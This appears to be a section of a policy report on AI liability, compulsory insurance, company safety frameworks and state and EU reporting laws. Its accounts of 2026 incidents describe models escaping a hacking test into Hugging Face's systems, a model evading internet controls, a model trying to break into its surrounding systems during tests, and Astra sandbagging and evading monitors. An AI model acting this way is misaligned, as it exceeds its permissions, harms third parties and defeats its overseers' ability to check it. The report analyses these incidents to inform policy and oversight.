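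The jury must also estimate the probability of a harm that never happened. Choosing 0.02% instead of 0.2% would reduce each participant's award from $20 million to $2 million, and honest experts could differ by more than a factor of ten. Weil accepts that this is a formidable difficulty but says every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some such estimate, at least implicitly. The jury would have the advantage of seeing how the system failed before making its estimate, whereas a regulator would have had to guess in advance. But many safety rules need less precision than a damages award. An official can require a test before release if the risk is anywhere between 0.02% and 2%.

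Near misses may also be too rare to serve Weil's purpose. His $2 billion award matches the expected cost of the catastrophe only if every deployment of such a system produces a near miss that ends in a successful suit. If one deployment in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. If fewer than one in twenty do, the necessary award exceeds $40 billion, and the developer in the example is judgment-proof again.

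Weil concedes that the scheme works poorly where such warnings are unlikely, or where the cheapest way to prevent small harms does little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem. But a developer could train a model not to deceive patients in clinical trials, which would remove the warning, without making the model any less likely to deceive people when more is at stake.

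A further difficulty is that courts award punitive damages on top of compensation in a successful suit, and a near miss that injures almost nobody may never lead to one. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is the kind of serious near miss Weil has in mind. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the models touched no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models did and for $100 million of computing for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

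### Compulsory insurance

Mandatory insurance can give a developer a reason to take precautions before a near miss occurs. If the law required the developer in the example to insure the whole $100 billion, an insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would set the premium at $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. The $300 million precaution would therefore leave the developer $200 million better off. The law has to require this insurance because a judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against damages it would never pay.

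Weil would increase the required insurance cover with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy the model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital instead. He says this would give a more cautious party a say in the decision, which helps when managers underestimate the danger. A government could also check before release whether the developer has the policy.

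This calculation holds only if the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium for it. Otherwise insurance makes matters worse, because a developer that pays the same premium however it behaves has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout mainly asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. They can leave part of the loss with the customer, inspect its premises, refuse to cover those who ignore safety standards, or fund safety research. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adjusts each premium based on what its inspectors find.

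Trout finds that insurers make this sort of effort when they hold a few large policies, when one loss could ruin them, and when they specialise in a single industry. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record. Research on environmental damage, including work on oil and gas drillers, suggests that compulsory insurance can reduce large accidents. Where policies are small and numerous, insurers tend to set a rough price and learn more about the risk only as claims come in. Insurers also do badly with deliberate crime, which matters because many of the worst AI scenarios involve a criminal or a terrorist.

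An insurer can also cut its losses without reducing harm. It pays out when a court finds its customer liable, so helping the customer win in court may be cheaper than helping prevent accidents. Trout cites research by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the policy scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damning information hidden. Under a negligence rule, a dominant insurer might even prefer low industry standards, because courts judge its customers against them. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best alongside clear, strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

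The record of cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers would supervise AI developers well. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements unevenly, and arguably helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS attributes much of this failure to insurers' inability to see how secure their customers were. Insurers could avoid this problem with AI, but they would need both better tests and access to models to tell a safe developer from a careless one.

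### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk rather than manage it. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued forms for January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The definition of generative AI covers any trained system able to create text, images, audio, video or code (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), which includes practically every frontier model. One of the forms excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

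These exclusions are optional. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), a law firm's advice to policyholders, says that cyber or property insurance may still cover some losses, such as those a business suffers when an AI failure forces it to stop work. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that state officials had approved over 80% of the requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use it.

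The insurance available to AI developers would cover only a very small fraction of the harms at issue. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is 0.3% of the loss in the worked example. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times the amount of OpenAI's cover, to settle a single copyright case. Specialist AI insurers generally limit cover to between $25 million and $50 million per customer, and Trout's employer is the insurer with the $50 million limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive moves money within a company and gives no outsider a reason to inspect the developer.

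One reason insurers are holding back is that a fault in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers can absorb large losses if they are independent of one another, as house fires in different cities usually are. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford an error by one AI company that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

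Insurers also lack information. CSIS describes a June 2026 analysis by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic restricted access to it. The restrictions, which keep the model away from criminals, also prevented insurers from examining it well enough to judge it, so they were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

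By July 2026 Verisk was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. A government can learn little from these exclusions about which model is dangerous, because an insurer that can't tell which of two developers is riskier will refuse to insure either.

Trout proposes that the government create the market. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure, each for $2 billion or more, and only against named catastrophes. The law would bar captives (insurers that the developers own) and push the industry to form a mutual insurer, with a compulsory pool of ordinary insurers as the fallback. From conversations with insurers, he expects that a few of them would cover several hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured, and that hardly any would go much past $500 million without government pressure. He thinks that under a broader requirement, of about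 $100 million for many AI companies, insurers would exclude catastrophes from their policies and the largest developers would use their captives.

A $2 billion policy would add little to the developer's incentive to take the precaution. It would raise the amount at stake by only 5%, from $40 billion to $42 billion, and at a fair price the precaution would reduce the premium by only $10 million a year. Even $20 billion of cover would bring the total to $60 billion, just enough for the precaution to break even. Trout's case therefore depends on what the insurer would do because it had $2 billion at risk, such as hiring specialists to study the worst outcomes and insisting on safeguards. Insurers have done this reasonably well for dangers they knew to look for, including nuclear accidents, but they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the pandemic lockdowns. Trout fairly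 points out that governments did not foresee those events either.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes a system of shared residual liability. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to how much risk it poses, perhaps using its computing power and AI revenue. He borrows the idea from the associations through which American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

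In the worked example, the disaster leaves $60 billion unpaid. If four rivals had to split that equally, each would owe $15 billion. The careless developer would still lose only its own $40 billion, so it has no new reason under this rule to take the precaution. Its rivals do have a new reason to want it to, because the precaution would save them a combined $300 million a year in expected costs. The developer would need only another $100 million a year for the precaution to be worth buying. The rivals could pay it to be careful, or refuse to cooperate with it until it was.

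Friedman expects AI developers to watch one another, share safety techniques, and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as some of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for clients. But law firms know roughly what malpractice looks like. AI developers guard their methods closely, and a company that let rivals inspect an unreleased model would give away what it most wants to protect. A formula based on computing power and revenue would also measure size better than care, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, and neither could lower its share by running better tests.

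Five companies with $40 billion each could still pay only $200 billion between them, a fifth of the cost of the catastrophe Weil describes. They might have less, because a disaster caused by one AI company would probably reduce the value of all of them. Friedman presents the scheme as one part of a larger system and says it cannot eliminate catastrophic risk by itself.

### The nuclear bargain

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy insurance up to a set amount and capped their liability. Since 1975, all operators have also had to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its own policy covers, much as Friedman proposes for AI. The public bears most of the risk beyond the cap. Congress has extended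 the act to 2065.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the act as a possible model for AI, and CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, wants governments to require liability insurance like that for nuclear plants. Weil rejects the comparison because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe. When they enforce strict safety rules, a cap on damages does little harm, since the operator has to take the precautions anyway. No regulator can yet write equivalent rules for very capable AI systems, so Weil wants developers to bear as much of the risk as possible. He thinks the act makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophe.

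The worked example supports Weil's view. If Congress capped the developer's liability at $20 billion, the precaution would save it $100 million a year in expected payments instead of $200 million. The cap would leave a rich company with the same weaker incentive to take care as a company that could not afford to pay more. Trout is less worried, because he thinks a company's safety efforts probably stop growing once the possible damages are large enough. A high cap would then reduce care only a little while making insurance cheaper. Neither Trout nor Weil has evidence from AI developers that settles the question.

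CSIS raises a more practical difficulty. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, and a reactor accident is a single event in one place. A fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and officials would have to decide which losses counted. CSIS still wants Congress to prepare a federal fund for catastrophic AI losses, mainly so that businesses can keep adopting AI. Unless developers paid for that protection according to their risk, the fund would give them even less reason to be careful. Trout has argued elsewhere that the government could charge them a risk-based premium for disasters no insurer will cover, which would amount to a tax on dangerous development. To set the tax, officials would need to know how much risk each developer poses, and liability was supposed to make that unnecessary.

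### Beyond the reach of damages

Some catastrophes would leave nobody able to pay and no court able to order payment. Weil acknowledges that a harm could be so disruptive that the legal system stopped working. An insurance premium paid the year before would still have given the developer a reason to take care, but the insurer's promise to compensate victims would be worthless. A developer that considered only its own finances would see that the worst outcomes cost it no more than bankruptcy.

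Insurance and shared liability could put informed outsiders inside a developer's offices before anyone is hurt, whereas ordinary lawsuits do so only afterward. An inspector from a mutual insurer might learn that a training run was going badly while there was still time to stop it. But the insurer would have no duty to tell the government unless the law created one, and its inspector would see only the runs the developer had declared. A company that trained a model secretly and without insurance would be breaking the law, but officials could enforce the law only if they had another way to find the run.

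## What company safety frameworks promise and how far companies keep to them

In a safety framework, a developer promises to take specified actions in response to what its own staff can see, including training runs that no insurer or official knows about. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework.

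### From a named danger to a decision

A company begins its safety framework by listing dangers. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's thresholds include chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind has added manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. The lists are public, but only the company can change its own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most contain almost no commitment to look for dangers not already on the list.

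Company frameworks set thresholds for each danger. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model with High capability until the company has sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

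The wording of a threshold can leave it unclear what would cross it. In February 2026 Anthropic described one of its thresholds as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of changes to the policy that this could mean either that AI models were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Researchers might well become twice as productive without models improving twice as fast, if chips were scarce. Five weeks later the company specified that it meant the models' progress. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

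The developer's staff then test the model, and if they don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, it can look safer than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Better models are also harder to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adds that recent models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Outside testers could repeat the work, but only with the access that the company gives them.

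If the model has crossed a threshold, the company has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule the advisory group. It also found it unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes.

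Anthropic has a somewhat more independent check. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. The trust can therefore learn more than most outsiders, but it has no duty to tell a government what it learns.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

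A public dispute over OpenAI's cyber threshold began in July 2026, after the company's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), several safety experts thought the models had already reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls.

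A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target or the attack was new. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Because the framework was published, the experts could quote OpenAI's own definition against it, but they had no way to make the company reconsider.

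On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for another model, Astra, which it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It did this although it had not yet shown that Astra was so capable, which seems right when tests are imprecise and a mistake could do great harm.

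By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also wrote an attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a single file.

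OpenAI then had to judge the safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards, such as the automatic classifiers that look for misuse, would have to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with opportunities to cheat. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

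On this evidence OpenAI decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gave no figure for the remaining risk, so an official reading the announcement could not tell how much risk the company considers acceptable. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning. Selected organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's main restriction was on Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, which only a small group of testers got.

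OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to sabotage a task, it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI stresses that in most of these tests it had told the model to evade monitoring. The results give little reason to doubt the Critical rating, since hiding abilities would have lowered the model's score, but they give more reason to doubt the reassuring tests, including the one in which Astra never tried to cheat.

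The framework gave officials four weeks' notice of a dangerous capability, a published definition to compare it with, and several results that were unflattering to the company. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, judged the safeguards and approved the release.

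### Scores for policies and for practice

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises its decisions. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The scores may be low partly because the field is young. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use. The gap between combined best practice and the median is widest for governance, at 75% against 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

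Most of the team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes AI risk management, and the criteria build on an earlier paper led by one of them. Other criteria would have given other percentages, but anyone can check the published documents for the vague wording the team points to. Many companies promise only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so a company that considered a pause and decided against it would have kept its promise.

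A document's score is also a poor guide to what the company does. Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not reflect actual practice, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company may have an excellent safety team despite a thin policy, or may ignore a detailed one.

The *AI Safety Index* also tries to cover what companies do in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

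The index grades safety frameworks separately from risk assessment, for which the experts were meant to look at the tests companies had run rather than their promises. Five of the nine companies got a better grade for their framework than for their risk assessment, and only Google DeepMind got a worse one. The comparison is rough, since most of the differences are small and the experts used different indicators for each area. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to any decision about release, which would make its thresholds almost meaningless in practice.

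The overall grades do not measure how well companies keep their promises. One indicator credits a company for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another credits it for taking part in the institute's own survey. A company could lose marks on both without breaking any commitment.

Outsiders depend largely on the companies for evidence about whether they kept particular promises. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed a test without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. It had also not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe, and the lapses do look minor. But the company chose what to examine,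 and one of its remedies was to extend the interval between tests from three months to six. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

Even a basic fact about how a company carries out its framework can be hard to establish. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI said the team still existed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Reading the company's Preparedness Framework could not have settled the dispute.

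### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic pledged to hold back any model that needed safeguards the company could not yet provide and, if necessary, to pause training until those safeguards were in place. Many people regarded this pledge as the core of the policy. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

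Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the product of more than two years' experience with the old one. Its main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others kept going, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the chance to study the most capable models and to influence how others built them. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore makes recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix on how Anthropic's commitments relate to what its competitors do. In April the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

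Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models it has deployed. In effect, it replaced a promise about what it would do with promises about what it would publish, which would give a government more information but less assurance about the company's conduct.

The *AI Safety Index* urges Anthropic to restore its pledge. It says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Before version 3.0 appeared, Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies which measure risk relative to their competitors could lower their standards together. If each developer may relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, the least careful company ends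 up setting the standard for the rest, which is close to the outcome Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

In February, Anthropic withdrew the pledge to pause that it had made in 2023, about three months after Stelling and colleagues had given its policy the highest score of the twelve they assessed. Any official who had relied on the pledge would have learned that the company could withdraw it at will. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would have made the world less safe, but its competitors were already racing when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause gives little assurance unless it holds when pausing would hurt the company.

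Anthropic explains the changes to its policy and marks them in most of the new versions it publishes. Stelling and colleagues note that without such records outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Outsiders still have a lot to keep up with, since version 3.4, effective from 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months.

OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, under changes it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, but it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it warned that Astra might be Critical, the company said it was rewriting the whole framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules may be stricter, since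 OpenAI wants them to cover monitoring and alignment throughout training. It does not appear to have published them by early December, and in the meantime it was applying a framework that it had described as too narrow.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026 although no law required them to, which is more surprising given the retreat from written pledges. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted ten days later. In September, another model in training got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a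 Chinese news report.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released in September. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes this as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the news site TechCrunch.

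These decisions count in favour of voluntary restraint. Despite fierce competition, OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable products, then added monitoring that it estimates uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A regulator would have struggled to order such specific measures so quickly. How much the frameworks influenced these decisions is less clear. OpenAI attributes its August slowdown both to the breach and to early signs that Astra might be Critical, and it might have paused after such a public failure even without a framework.

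Outsiders can confirm very little of this. They can see that customers do not have GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether OpenAI's staff are using it. The public heard about the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, and only the company knows which runs stopped. Smaller runs continued, so its chips were not all idle. To an outsider, a delay looks much the same whether the cause is caution, a shortage of chips or a software fault. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models and records, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. The evaluators may be able to check the next pause.

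Competition makes such pauses more expensive. Suppose a month's pause would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales if its rivals paused too, but $1 billion if they carried on and took its customers. Managers willing to give up $500 million for the extra safety would pause under a common rule but not alone. OpenAI now makes a similar argument for shared standards, citing the competitive cost of its September pause, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained of having to choose without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

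Anthropic's argument against pausing while rivals continue is much stronger for a one-year pause than for a two-week one, because few customers or researchers would leave within two weeks. The pauses whose length the companies have disclosed lasted between 11 days and six weeks. They are decent evidence that a developer will accept a short delay to repair its safeguards, but they don't show what it would do if nobody knew how to make its next model safe and a rival was about to release its own.

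By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a slowdown or pause in some circumstances. The *AI Safety Index* points out that each offer depended on other companies, in several countries, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of the three specified what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

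On 30 November OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI could surpass human abilities, and said developers should show that their safeguards are adequate before they cross each one. It suggested measuring progress with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different developers' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them on its private code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

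## Reporting duties and outside auditors

A legislature can make a company answer for its safety promises without watching any of its training runs. It can require the company to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, let its employees warn officials, and allow an outside audit. A published framework gives officials a fixed text to hold the company to, and the duty to follow it lets them penalize a breach. Incident reports and warnings from staff can reveal facts the company would rather not disclose. An auditor can check some of the company's claims that officials would otherwise have to trust.

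### What California's law requires

California was the first American state to put most of these duties into law for frontier models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

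A developer of that size must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its safety assessments. Every three months, or on another schedule it has given the state, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. Officials therefore learn only what the company's staff have concluded about internal deployment.

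The act lets each company set its own safety standard. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," says Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The company must then follow those rules, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep them vague. A developer that stops testing after five days breaks the law if it promised a week, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

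SB 53 also lets a company change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. So the law would not have made Anthropic keep its pledge to pause, but it does make it risky for a company to ignore a promise that is still on its website.

The act also bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose a catastrophic risk, and allows those employees to sue over retaliation. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who came across an alarming test result might have to rely on other laws for protection.

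### Three states and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, differed a good deal from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on the condition that it be amended, and by March 2026 the amendment had brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. He points out that only Illinois requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

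The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must use other means to show the regulator that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

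| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Largely the same | Largely the same | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
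| Who checks | State officials, with no compulsory audit | A new state office, with no compulsory audit | An independent auditor | The EU's AI Office and, with exceptions, outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

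The largest difference is in the penalties. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission has had the power to fine these companies only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how large a fine it would be willing to impose.

The European arrangement also gives officials more information at a useful time. A developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office its framework and then, normally before the model goes on the market, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Independent evaluators should have tested the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The last exception could matter a good deal while few evaluators have the necessary skills.

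Despite these differences, all four sets of rules start from a framework that the company writes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach. Support for it crosses the usual political lines. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

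### SB 53's first year

Nobody outside the California government seems to know how many incident reports it received in 2026. The act keeps individual reports out of the public record and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized annual summary, starting in January 2027. The low number of publicly known cases is therefore no evidence that little went wrong or that companies failed to report.

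In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, the most serious publicly known incident of the summer. California said the incident did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That reading is plausible under the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls can count without an injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A serious near miss that injures nobody can therefore fall outside both categories.

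Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames this gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier, broader bill. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself asked California in August to extend SB 53 to incidents during training and evaluation. European officials might have had a better claim to a report, since the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category with a five-day deadline.

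The duty to follow a published framework has been tested more publicly. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements, separate from the Preparedness Framework under which it rated Astra. In the new framework, OpenAI undertakes to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini found no such tiers in the safety documents for the next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

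OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini it was confident that it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI assessed Astra's abilities and gave it the highest available rating. It is weaker for loss of control, which is not a category assessed under the Preparedness Framework. A court might still decide that the tiers only describe OpenAI's practices and do not commit the company to anything about particular models.

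Only the state's attorney general can bring that case, because SB 53 does not let private parties sue. He does not appear to have sued any developer under the act by early December 2026. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter sceptical of the alarm about AI, mentions in passing that he had subpoenaed OpenAI, but it does not give the subject and is the only source for the claim. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Even so, compulsory publication allowed a small non-profit with no access to OpenAI's models to identify a specific alleged breach by comparing two public documents.

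### Trust but verify

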